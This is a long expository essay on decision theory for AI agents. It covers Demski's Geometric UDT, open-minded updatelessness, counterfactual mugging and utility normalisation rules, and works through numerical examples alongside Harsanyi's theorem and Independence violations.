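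The commenter raised a similar objection by asking whether cross-world preferences bring us back to the first reading of the 50%. In an earlier draft included with the final reply, Demski comes close to conceding this, writing that the case for tying the machine's values to ours relies on our preferences not being cross-world. In the final reply, Demski instead defends the guarantee by comparing it to a statistician's demand for a method that works whatever the true value turns out to be. Demski suggests that Knightian uncertainty about values (uncertainty that we cannot express as probabilities) might justify such a demand. This position is coherent, but it gives up the 50–50 prior with which the example began. Someone who keeps that prior and has cross-world preferences still has no reason to choose an average of 95 over one of 100.

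Two other comments suggest changing the machine's goal. According to one, people want the outcome of some good process for working out whether puppies or rainbows are right, rather than a probability-weighted mixture of the two, so a well-built machine would follow that process. The other proposes that the machine match its output to the values it observes locally, instead of maximising one pattern across all worlds, which would turn the second example into the first.

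Demski's essay suggests hesitating before ruling out cross-world preferences by design, because human values may include some. Anyone who cares what happens in the Game of Life as an abstract mathematical structure, and not just when someone runs it on a computer, already has such a preference. A machine that could represent only local preferences would leave that concern out.

### The debt to open-minded updatelessness

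Demski presents Geometric UDT as a model of some ideas in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023). That paper concerns agents that have not yet thought of every relevant possibility. An agent that commits early may later become aware of something that would have changed its commitment. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old policy anyway, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

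They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must either dare or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy and then moves first. If her policy is to always dare, a normal opponent swerves and she gets a utility of 0. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1. A crazy opponent always dares, so if Alice also dares, they crash and she gets −10. Always daring is therefore better as long as the chance of a crazy opponent is below 10%.

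Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents until she sees her opponent dare. If she is open-minded and decides that her prior for them should have been above 10%, she swerves. But a normal opponent can foresee this and dare just to put the idea into her head. Macé and colleagues accept that open-minded agents can be exploited in this way, but they still prefer the open-minded policy because it is best under the prior the agent now endorses.

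An open-minded updateless agent changes its prior when it thinks of something new. Demski's 2024 essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, introduces a different reason for changing it. The hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other, and their weights depend on the result, so the two sides of a fair coin might not each get a weight of 50%. In a comment on the essay, one of the originators of open-mindedness pointed out that their version covered two sources of revision, becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Bargaining could change the prior without either, because the agent may have had all its hypotheses, and thought about them as carefully as it could, from the start.

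The 2024 essay also applies the product to counterfactual mugging, where the zero point is now having no money. Omega tosses one coin and makes its usual offer five times to an agent with $500.

| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
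| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent agrees twice. An agent that added up dollars would agree all five times, since each payment raises its average by $4,950. The first agent would never agree if the default were to refuse, as it is in *Geometric UDT*. Demski had already noticed this difficulty in 2024, writing that the branch that pays "simply loses out". The essay suggests that the agent might agree to some muggings as part of a larger bargain. For instance, if Omega also played the game with heads and tails reversed, paying both times would leave the agent $9,900 better off whichever way the coin landed. Whether the agent can make such a bargain depends on whether it negotiates one decision at a time or all of them together.

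### Lizards and other improbable parties

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises the problem of a prior that includes Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful everywhere else. If this world has a high enough probability, an ordinary updateless agent refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth in order to earn the lizards' reward. Demski asked whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring such a world, on the grounds that its demands are too greedy.

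The procedure that Demski published a year later seems to make the problem worse. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, and both sides of Omega's coin belong to the Earth hypothesis. The default policy is updateful, so the zero point for Lizard World includes the lizards' full reward. Any policy of paying Omega on Earth would forfeit that reward and put Lizard World below its zero point. The agent must therefore refuse, even if the probability of Lizard World is one in a trillion. With the weighted sum, it would refuse only if the reward multiplied by that probability exceeded what it stood to gain from Omega.

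One commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that lizards would have much influence on an ordinary updateless agent, since for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but did not expect everything to cancel out. Two such worlds cancel in a weighted sum if they have equal weight and equal stakes, but in a product of gains each blocks the behaviour that the other rewards.

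The problem with exactly opposed utility functions recurs here. A gain of x under one is a loss of x under the other, so both must stay at zero. If an improvement is worth 10 under a third hypothesis and doesn't affect the other two, the product is 0 × 0 × 10 = 0, the same as for the default, so the agent has no reason to make the improvement. Demski thinks the proposal can probably be improved here.

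An obvious repair is to multiply only the gains of hypotheses that can gain without a loss to any other. If the agent can randomise, it can mix the policies that help each of these hypotheses, so that they all gain and the product is positive. The agent would then make the improvement that helps the third hypothesis.

The repair doesn't cope as well with hypotheses that are almost exactly opposed. Suppose the agent has one unit of a resource to divide between two projects. Spending it all on project A would bring a gain of 0.001 under each of two hypotheses that disagree about everything else. Spending it all on project B would bring a gain of 10 under a third hypothesis. If the agent spends x on project A and the hypotheses have equal weight, the product is proportional to x²(1 − x), which is highest when x is 2/3. So the agent spends two thirds of the resource on gains of less than 0.001.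 If project A were worth exactly nothing to the pair, the agent would spend everything on project B. An agent with no common scale cannot dismiss a gain as trivial, because a change of units would turn 0.001 into 1,000.

The repair also fails if the prior contains the exact opposite of every utility function in it, because no change can then be an improvement for all of them. Demski expects this to be common when the hypotheses are represented using machine-learning techniques. The essay suggests requiring improvements only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes actual human values. Hypotheses outside the coalition, including the lizard ones, could then no longer block a change. But someone would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and the default would not protect those.

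### One player or five?

Lizard World had a veto because it counted as a separate party. Garrabrant's earlier example, from November 2022, shows that a lot can depend on the division into parties even when nobody has a veto.

Someone divides their time between playing video games and trying to save the world. The desire to save the world has a weight of 2/3 and the desire to play has a weight of 1/3. There are five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of effort in world i is i times as likely to succeed as one in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of time the agent spends on saving the world if it is in world i. The desire to save the world is cross-world. Its utility is proportional to

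S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

Suppose first that a single player represents the desire for games in all five worlds. Its utility is the total time for games, 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅). The zero points are no effort to save the world and no games. The weighted product is highest when the agent only plays in worlds 1 and 2 and only works in worlds 3, 4 and 5. S is then 12 and the time for games is 2. A little more work in world i raises the logarithm of the product at a rate of (2/3)(i/12) = i/18 by increasing S, and lowers it at a rate of (1/3)(1/2) = 1/6 by reducing the time for games. The gain is larger than the loss when i is above 3, equal to it when i is 3, and smaller when i is below 3.

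Garrabrant objects that this treats the desire for games as if it were cross-world. Someone in world 5 who wants to play gets nothing out of the games that they would have played in world 1. So Garrabrant replaces the single player with five, one for each world, with utilities of 1 − pᵢ and weights of 1/15. The agent now maximises the fifteenth root of

S¹⁰ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅).

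To find the best policy without calculus, we multiply the factor for world i by 10i, which changes only its unit. The fifteen factors, ten of which are S, then always add up to 150, so their average is 10. Their geometric mean is never higher than this average, and equals it only if all the factors are the same. The best policy therefore makes each factor 10, which gives pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

| World | Value of an hour's effort | Time saving the world, one player for games | Time saving the world, five players for games |
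|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

With five players, the agent plays at least some games in every world. S falls from 12 to 10, which is what the agent would achieve by working two thirds of the time in every world. It still works more than two thirds of the time in world 5, because the desire to save the world is strong in every world and concerns what happens in the other worlds.

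To support the division into five, Garrabrant imagines asking the part that wants to play, before it knows which world it is in, how it would like its games distributed. Garrabrant expects it to prefer an equal distribution to a larger total concentrated in a few worlds. A player that maximised its expected time for games would choose the larger total. Garrabrant's answer therefore depends on the disputed claim that the agent should not simply average this desire over the worlds, and someone who would gladly accept the larger total has no reason to divide the player.

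The division would matter even more with the default of *Geometric UDT*. An updateful agent that knows its world and splits its time according to the two weights works two thirds of the time in each world. If there is one player for games, the default gives that player 5/3 and S 10. Playing in worlds 1 and 2 and working in the rest raises these values to 2 and 12, and is still the best policy. If there are five players, none may fall below its default of 1/3. The agent can then work no more than two thirds of the time in any world, so S cannot rise above 10 and the agent keeps the default.

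### Is the coin toss inside a hypothesis or between two?

In counterfactual mugging, the division into hypotheses can reverse the decision even when the coin, the amounts and the default stay the same. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, an agent whose default is to refuse still refuses, as before. If they belong to the same hypothesis, the agent first takes the ordinary average over them, which gives paying a single gain of $4,950, so the agent pays.

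An agent with a single hypothesis behaves exactly like an updateless agent that maximises the weighted sum. An agent that treats every possible observation as a separate hypothesis departs from the updateful policy only to make trades that cause no loss after any observation. Geometric UDT therefore covers a range of agents, from fully updateless to almost updateful, and does not determine where in this range an agent should be.

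The essay's hypotheses are about what humans value, which suggests that a fact separates hypotheses if it changes what the agent wants, and otherwise belongs inside them. Under this rule, an agent that wants money however the coin lands should pay Omega. An agent that wants money on heads and a family ring on tails should treat the two sides as separate hypotheses and keep the ring, no matter what Omega offers. This fits the reason for using the product, which is that the agent can average within a hypothesis, where it has a common unit, and has to bargain only where it has none.

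But the difference can be a matter of degree. Suppose the coin also changes the agent's aims slightly, so that on tails it spends a small part of its money on different things. If this is enough to make tails a separate hypothesis, an agent that was ready to give up $100 now refuses to give up a cent. If it isn't, someone has to say how large a change would be enough, which is hard without comparing utilities across worlds.

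Demski also believes we can restate the whole proposal in terms of uncertainty about which prior is correct. That makes it harder to say where a coin toss belongs, because two hypotheses about the correct prior may have the same values and differ only about the coin.

### What probability exponents can repair

Using probabilities as exponents keeps the agent's choice the same when someone splits a hypothesis by an irrelevant detail. In the example with gains from trade, suppose we divide the rainbow hypothesis into three equal parts, according to whether a die shows a low, middle or high number. Without exponents, the rainbow gain counts three times, and the agent makes rainbows in the rainbow world with a probability of 1/8 instead of carrying out the full swap. With exponents, each part has a weight of 1/6, so the three together keep the original weight of 1/2 and the agent makes the full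 swap. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* traces this justification to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who in 1972 derived prior probabilities as exponents from an axiom about splitting one type of player into two with the same actions and utilities.

The reasoning also works in reverse, because an exponent can stand for a number of identical parties. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) credits Ehud Kalai with showing that any bargaining problem with unequal weights reduces to one with equal weights and more players. Garrabrant's fifteen factors are an example, since ten of them represent the desire to save the world.

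Doubling a gain under a hypothesis with probability p multiplies the score by 2^p, whether the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 10 to 20, so doubling always counts for less under a less probable hypothesis. One commenter worried that the exponents give improbable hypotheses more weight when gains are below 1. Raising a fraction to a smaller power does make it larger, but this does not affect the choice.

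Exponents do not help when the gains differ between the parts. In Garrabrant's example, the five players each have a weight of 1/15, for a total equal to the single player's 1/3, but the agent still chooses a different policy. Exponents also do not weaken a veto, because the rule against losses does not involve probabilities.

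## Can utilities be put on a standard scale before they are added?

The vetoes arise because the product measures gains from a default. An agent that wants to avoid them can return to the weighted sum and set its scale factors by a rule, called a normalisation. For instance, it could count the gap between the best and worst policies as one unit in every world. A normalisation uses the shape of each world's utility function, so the function's original unit makes no difference, and it doesn't need a zero point.

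### Three rules and a case where they disagree

Each available policy yields a utility in a given world. Max, min and mean are the highest, lowest and average of these utilities. The variance is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance.

| Rule | Scale factor | What counts as one unit in every world |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1/(max − min) | The gap between the best policy and the worst |
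| Maximum minus mean | 1/(max − mean) | The gap between the best policy and an average one |
| Variance | 1/σ | The typical distance of a policy from the average |

If all policies have the same utility in a world, the formulas would divide by zero, but the agent can leave that world out because it can't affect the choice.

Suppose two worlds have equal weight and the agent has four policies. The last three columns show sums of the rescaled utilities, leaving out the equal weights.

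| Policy | World A | World B | Sum by range | Sum by maximum minus mean | Sum by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Normalising by range ties the first three policies, while using maximum minus mean favours the second or third and using variance favours the first. Good policies are rarer in A, where the mean utility is 1/4, than in B, where it is 1/2. The best policy is therefore further above the mean in A (3/4) than in B (1/2), so normalising by maximum minus mean gives A's utilities less weight. Normalising by variance gives them more weight, because most policies in A have a utility of zero and the standard deviation is therefore only 0.43, compared with 0.5 in B.

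### What a world would pay for control

Stuart Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets several of these rules in terms of how much utility someone would give up to change how the decision is made. The most they would give up becomes the unit. For range, this is the most they would give up to make the decision themselves instead of leaving it to a nemesis who wants to minimise their utility. For maximum minus mean, the alternative is a random process instead of a nemesis. Variance does not fit this interpretation because it depends on squared utilities.

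In the earlier post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong calls maximum minus mean the most appealing rule because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best. Range (maximum minus minimum) also depends on the worst outcome, which no agent aims for, and Armstrong suspects that this leaves an agent open to extortion.

A commenter on the 2019 post asked what it means to "pay in utility". The answer was that it means accepting something bad outside the decision to get one's way inside it. Such a trade takes place within one world, so it can show that control over the decision on tails is worth as much to the agent as something else it wants on tails, but not how that value compares with anything on heads. The rule is the further assumption that control is worth the same in both worlds.

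Another commenter preferred to scale utility functions so that $1 has the same value under each, but this doesn't work for an agent that doesn't care about money if the coin lands tails. The commenter suggested using a small fraction of everything the agent owns instead, then noticed a worse problem. If a utility function has diminishing returns, an extra dollar adds more utility when the agent is spending less on that function's goals. The rule then lowers the function's weight, so the agent spends even less on those goals and, in the limit, spends nothing.

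### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge normalisation rules by a principle of "equal say". Under this principle, if someone finds two moral theories equally credible, the theories should have equal influence over that person's decisions.

They argue that range normalisation fails this test. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act at the top or the bottom of its scale. Under range normalisation, a lie is therefore as bad according to absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are according to utilitarianism, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. The same holds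 even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

They object that maximum minus mean treats mirror images differently. World A's utilities in the example are 1, 0, 0, 0. If we reverse them to −1, 0, 0, 0, the gap between maximum and mean falls from 3/4 to 1/4, so the reversed function gets three times the scale factor. Normalising by range or variance gives both functions the same scale factor.

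Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then make equal say precise in two ways. The first is geometric. A utility function over n options is a point in n-dimensional space, and the functions that are indifferent between all options form a line through that space. A function on the line has no say, so they measure a function's say by its distance from the line. The nearest point on the line has the function's mean in every place, and the distance to it is

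√[(u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²] = √n × σ.

When everyone has the same options, setting utilities at equal distance from the line gives them equal variance. World A is 0.87 from the line and world B is 1, so the rule shrinks B more. Equal distance means equal variance only if distance is measured in the ordinary straight-line way. If distance is the largest difference for any one option, the same argument leads to equalising the range. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument leads to equalising the average distance from the median. They favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, though they admit it is not obviously correct.

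The second argument uses the idea of voting power. It starts from complete uncertainty about how someone's credence will be divided among utility functions, then adds a small amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this addition changes the choice between two options is proportional to d, the absolute difference between the options' rescaled utilities under that function. If the choice does change, the gain measured by that function is also d. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance. So the added credence brings every function the same expected benefit only if all the variances are equal. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, the average of d would have to be equal instead, which gives the mean absolute difference rule.

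This argument doesn't depend on a choice of geometry, but it assumes that, before the credences are known, each option is as likely as any other to come out best. An updateless agent knows its weights and utility functions when it chooses its policy, so those functions can have equal influence on average across the choices it might have faced without having equal influence on the one it faces. In the four-policy example, normalising by variance gives A its best policy and B nothing.

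Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this for theories whose stakes are comparable, since a theory on which little is at stake should get little weight. They defend giving theories equal say only where there is no fact about how the stakes compare. The same restriction seems right for worlds, because normalising, like the product, ignores any comparison of stakes that the agent can already make.

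### Policies that nobody would choose

We can add a fifth policy to the example, worth −9 in A and 0 in B. It is dominated, meaning that some other policy is better in one world and worse in none. Policy 4, for instance, is better in A and equally good in B.

| Policy | Sum by range | Sum by maximum minus mean | Sum by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.04 |

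The new policy increases A's range from 1 to 10, which cuts A's scale factor to a tenth of its previous value. Range normalisation, which had ranked the first three policies equally, now favours B. Variance normalisation has the same weakness, and here the new policy reverses its earlier choice.

One reply is to measure the spread over undominated policies only. That removes policy 5 and policy 4, which policy 1 dominates. Policies 1, 2 and 3 then tie under normalisation by range or variance, while normalisation by maximum minus mean still favours B. Normalisation by variance had favoured policy 1 only because it included policy 4, which the agent would never adopt.

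However, the repair is fragile. If the fifth policy were worth 1.01 in B instead of 0, no other policy would dominate it, so it would again stretch A's range to 10 and the agent would again choose policy 2 or 3.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), also by Armstrong, replaces the average policy with the random-dictator lottery over the worlds' favourite policies. Each world's unit is the gap in its utility between its best policy and this lottery, so a policy affects the scales only if it is some world's favourite. In the example, the gap is 1/2 in both worlds, with or without the original fifth policy. But if the fifth policy is worth 1.01 to B, it becomes B's favourite by a hundredth and widens A's gap from 1/2 to 5.

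Armstrong also points out that this rule counts probability twice. Suppose two worlds have weights of 90% and 10%, and each world's utility is one unit lower under the other's favourite than under its own. The lottery picks the likelier world's favourite 90% of the time, so that world's gap is only 0.1, while the other's is 0.9. Dividing the weights by the gaps gives 9 and 0.11. The likelier world then counts 81 times as much as the other, though it is only nine times as probable. A commenter on the 2018 post had suggested taking the variance over the same lottery of favourites. With two worlds this avoids the double counting, because both standard deviations are 0.3.

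### How many policies are there?

Policies 2 and 3 have the same utilities in both worlds. They may be two ways of doing one thing, as in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's example of flicking a railway switch to the left or to the right. If we merge them, A's utilities are 1, 0, 0 and B's are 0, 1, 0. The two worlds are then symmetrical, and all three rules tie the worlds' favourite policies. The rules disagreed in the first table only because we counted policies 2 and 3 separately. Such copies don't affect Range, because they don't change the best or worst utility.

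Variance can be defended on the grounds that it is calculated using a measure, which assigns each option a share of the space of possibilities. When an option splits in two, the parts divide its measure and the variance stays the same. A measure also lets variance handle many utility functions that have no highest or lowest value, for which range is undefined. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the credence that the decision-maker would give each option before having any evidence. Armstrong considers counting all deterministic policies equally or weighting them by their complexity. An agent that could not say how many dollars the ring is worth must now assign a measure to each policy, and the measure it chooses can determine whether it keeps the ring.

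Counting policies equally has an especially awkward result for updateless agents. Suppose the agent will receive letter X or letter Y, with equal probability, and must answer yes or no. Only the answer to X matters in world A, and only the answer to Y matters in world B. A right answer is worth 1. In each world, two of the four policies have an expected utility of 1/2 and the other two have 0, so the standard deviation σ is 1/4.

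Now suppose letter Y may come in blue ink or black, with equal probability. The agent can answer differently for each colour, so there are eight policies. In B, a quarter of them yield 1/2, half yield 1/4 and a quarter yield 0, so σ falls to about 0.18 and B's scale factor rises by 41%. With a hundred equally likely shades of ink, the scale factor would be ten times its original value. The range and the maximum minus the mean do not change. Armstrong calls this failure "a big worry" for variance, since every situation has countless details of this kind.

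The version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer avoids the problem because it calculates the variance within each decision, then averages across decisions. Splitting letter Y by colour leaves that average unchanged. But the stakes of one decision sometimes depend on what the agent does in another. In Dai's example of the red and blue rooms, the value of answering "yes" in one room depends on the agent's answer in the other.

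### Before observing or after?

Amartya Sen distinguished narrow normalisation, which uses only the options in the decision at hand, from broad normalisation, which uses all the decisions that might arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the broad kind. Two of them also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, which tentatively favours the narrow kind, partly because people can survey the options in front of them but not all conceivable ones.

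With only two options, all the narrow rules agree. They make the preferred option better by the same amount in every world, so the option preferred in the worlds with more total weight wins. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, paying and refusing therefore tie, whatever Omega offers. The amounts matter only if the agent measures the scale over a wider set of policies. Suppose the best and worst lives it could lead are $1 million apart on heads, and losing the ring accounts for a tenth of the gap between the best and worst on tails. If the agent normalises by range, $10,000 is worth a hundredth of a unit and the ring a tenth, so it keeps the ring unless Omega offers more than $100,000.

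Narrow rules can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rank three options, from best to worst, as CBA, ACB and BAC. Then B beats A with 0.7 of the credence, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6. An agent that permanently commits to one policy makes only one decision, so it can't cycle through a series of choices. It still has to decide whether to set the scales once, over whole policies, or reset them after each observation, over the acts that remain available.

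Fixing the scales once and fixing them again later can lead to different choices, and fixing them again can be worse in every world. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent draws a card with one of those numbers on it. The card carries no information about which world is real. The agent then chooses between two acts. The first is worth 10 in the world whose number is on the card and 0 in the other two. The second is worth 0 in that world and 1 in each of the other two.

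| When the agent fixes the scales | Act after every card | Expected utility in each world |
|---|---|---|
| Once, over whole policies | The first | 3.33 |
| Again after each card | The second | 0.67 |

Before the agent sees the card, the three worlds are symmetrical, so any of the rules gives them equal scales, and the first act wins by 10 to 2. If the agent rescales after seeing the card, the 10 in one world and the 1 in each of the others all become one unit, and the second act wins by 2 to 1. The agent has kept its prior weights throughout, so the change of scales alone makes it give up a trade from which all three worlds would have gained.

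An agent that fixes the scales only once must choose when to do so. Suppose that in one world nearly everything the agent wants depends on what it does today, and its later acts can change its utility there by at most one part in ten billion. In another world, everything depends on a project that takes ten years. If the agent normalises by range now, today's act in the first world counts as much as the project in the second. If it normalises in two days, it scales up the small difference it can still make in the first world ten billion times, so that this difference counts as much as the whole project. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that an agent whose measure changes as it learns may choose an option knowing that it will later wish it had chosen another.

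The natural choice for an updateless agent is to normalise its utilities when it ranks its policies. This works only if it can already list those policies. If it later thinks of a new one, it must either keep scales that ignore the new policy or change the exchange rates between utilities that it uses to compare all the others.

One objection in the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* concerned total utilitarianism, which values the sum of all wellbeing and so has far more at stake in a large universe. Someone who fixes the scales before learning the universe's size will devote almost everything to total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost nothing if it turns out to be smaller. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but found that the separately scaled utilities no longer average to the original one.

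The swing looks less like a mistake from the prior standpoint. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have room for 1 unit of wellbeing or 100, and the rival view has 1 unit at stake either way. If the scales are fixed in advance by range, total utilitarianism prevails in the large universe and the rival view in the small one, giving them expected utilities of 50 and 0.5. If each size had its own scales, equal weights would produce a tie every time, and settling the ties by coin toss would give expected utilities of about 25 and 0.5. Fixing the scales in advance therefore doesn't lower the rival view's expected utility, though its supporters may regret the arrangement once they find themselves in the large universe.

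### Fixed scales and the scale set by the product

The product also gives each world a scale, one divided by the world's gain, but this is determined only once the agent has found the best policy. In Armstrong's terms, the unit is the difference in a world's utility between the zero-point policy and the policy the agent adopts. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* arrived at this by correcting an earlier proposal to equalise the gap between each function's best policy and the adopted one. Under that proposal, a function that does worse has a wider gap, so it gets a smaller scale and does worse still. Measuring up from a default, "as in Nash", has the opposite effect, because the functions that have gained least get the most weight.

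Adding normalised utilities and maximising their product can give different results when a resource can be divided. The student with ten places in her timetable has a utility range of 30 units in the medicine world and 20 in the music world. After normalising by range, each place is worth a tenth of a unit in the world where it counts, whatever units she started with. With weights of 60% on medicine and 40% on music, she takes ten medicine courses. If the weight on medicine fell to 49%, she would take ten music courses. Normalising by variance or by maximum minus mean gives the same result. Maximising the product would give her six medicine courses and four music courses at the 60/40 weights.

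A normalised sum also seems to ignore both the units and the zeros, which Endriss says no ranking of the usual kind can do. It can do this because its scale factors depend on which policies are available, so adding a third policy can change how it ranks two others, as policy 5 did. The product avoids this if its zero is a named policy. With policy 4 as the zero point, policy 5 brings a loss in A, so the agent excludes it, and the best choice is still a fair coin toss between policy 1 and policy 2 or 3. If each world's zero were instead the worst available level, the product would switch to policy 2 or 3, much as the research on rats changed Abdullah's decision.

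## Is geometric aggregation consistent across choices and over time?

The exchange rates implied by the product can change whenever the set of available policies changes. This need not be a problem for an agent that makes only one choice, but an agent that makes several could trade at one rate today and another tomorrow. An agent that uses a weighted sum with fixed scales always trades at the same rate. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under some widely accepted conditions, no other rule is possible.

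### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about the members of a society. With worlds in place of people, it has three premises:

- The agent's preferences in each world obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- So do its overall preferences, which rank policies for all the worlds together.
- Policies that are equally good in every world are equally good overall, and a Pareto improvement is better overall.

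It follows that the agent ranks policies by a weighted sum of the worlds' utilities, with positive weights.

The proof is short if the agent can choose between policies at random. By the third premise, the overall value V of a policy depends only on its list of utilities, one for each world. A fair coin toss between two policies has a utility halfway between theirs in every world, by the first premise, and an overall value halfway between theirs, by the second. At other odds, the utilities and the overall value are averages weighted by the probability of each policy, so V changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two lists. V therefore has the form w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, plus a constant.

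The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, in the case of moral theories, many overall rankings satisfy the premises, each with its own weights, and that the choice among them seems arbitrary.

### A coin toss that beats both of its outcomes

When all gains are positive, the weighted product respects Pareto improvements, and it uses ordinary expected utilities within each world. It is also complete, transitive and continuous. Since it isn't a weighted sum, it must violate the one remaining axiom, Independence.

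In the earlier example, policies A and B each scored 3, and a fair coin toss between them scored 5. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so Independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed with A at even odds. But mixing A with itself just gives A, and the agent prefers the coin toss that results from mixing B with A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same step to show that the product violates Independence, but they do not count this as an objection in itself. They are more troubled by the compromises the product favours. James wants to divide a charity budget between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure which matters more. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to spending, the product makes him indifferent between dividing the budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt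 that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

### Alice, Bob and the job offer

Garrabrant accepts that geometric rationality violates Independence and defends the violation with an example. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will take the offer if it comes. If it doesn't, Garrabrant thinks they should move to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the more likely case.

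The following gains are made up to fit the story, with equal weights for Alice and Bob.

| Option | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Alice and Bob, as a couple, prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with the same 80% chance of California. If they are choosing only between the two cities, moving from Boston to Atlanta would raise Alice's gain by half but cut Bob's by two thirds. With an 80% chance of California, changing the fallback from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's expected gain by 10% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%.

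Garrabrant describes this as a preference for fairness that takes account of what happens in other worlds, and thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences the same way. Garrabrant agrees that if Bob and Alice could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and make the transfer afterwards, but assumes that moving to Boston is so large a decision that Bob could not compensate Alice for it. Compensation is harder still between possible worlds, because the agent on heads cannot compensate the agent on tails unless someone like Omega links the two.

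### Making utility depend on the offer

The couple can restore Independence by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after the offer failed" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" become different outcomes, and the couple's utility function can rank Atlanta above Boston in one case and below it in the other. They then care about facts such as whether the offer came, and maximise expected utility as usual.

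But the couple's utility function has to depend on how likely the offer was, as well as on whether it came. If the chance of an offer had been 10%, the product would have been higher with Boston as the fallback, at 7.4 against about 5.5. Yet in both cases the couple end up without an offer and choose between the same two cities.

This changes what the scale measures. Moving from Boston to Atlanta gains Alice one unit and loses Bob two, so a weighted sum favours Atlanta only if one of Alice's units counts for more than two of Bob's. At the couple's best plan, the product makes one of Alice's units count for 8.2/2.2, or about 3.7, of Bob's. If California had never been possible, it would have counted for 1.5. Bob likes Boston equally in both cases, and the rate changes because of how well he could expect to do in California.

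The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which prompted a long debate in 2026, objects to such redescriptions in general. If an outcome can include anything about its context, no behaviour can violate Independence, and we can no longer use the axiom to show that any behaviour is irrational. This objection is too broad, because some redescriptions add something that is part of the outcome itself, such as the disappointment a person feels in it. But the 80% chance of an offer has no such effect on life in Atlanta, so including it in the outcome makes sense only if the couple care about fairness between what happened and what might have happened. The redescription therefore puts the preference Garrabrant set out to defend into the utility function.

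### Why Demski and Garrabrant can both be right

Demski writes in *Geometric UDT* that the proposal obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, while Garrabrant's geometric rationality does not. This is puzzling because both use a product of gains.

Garrabrant is describing the product's ranking of all lotteries, which violates Independence, whereas Demski is describing the policy that the agent chooses. When the agent can randomise, this policy also maximises a weighted sum over the available set, as the derivation of the implied weights showed. Anyone who saw only this choice could take the agent for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with an unusual prior.

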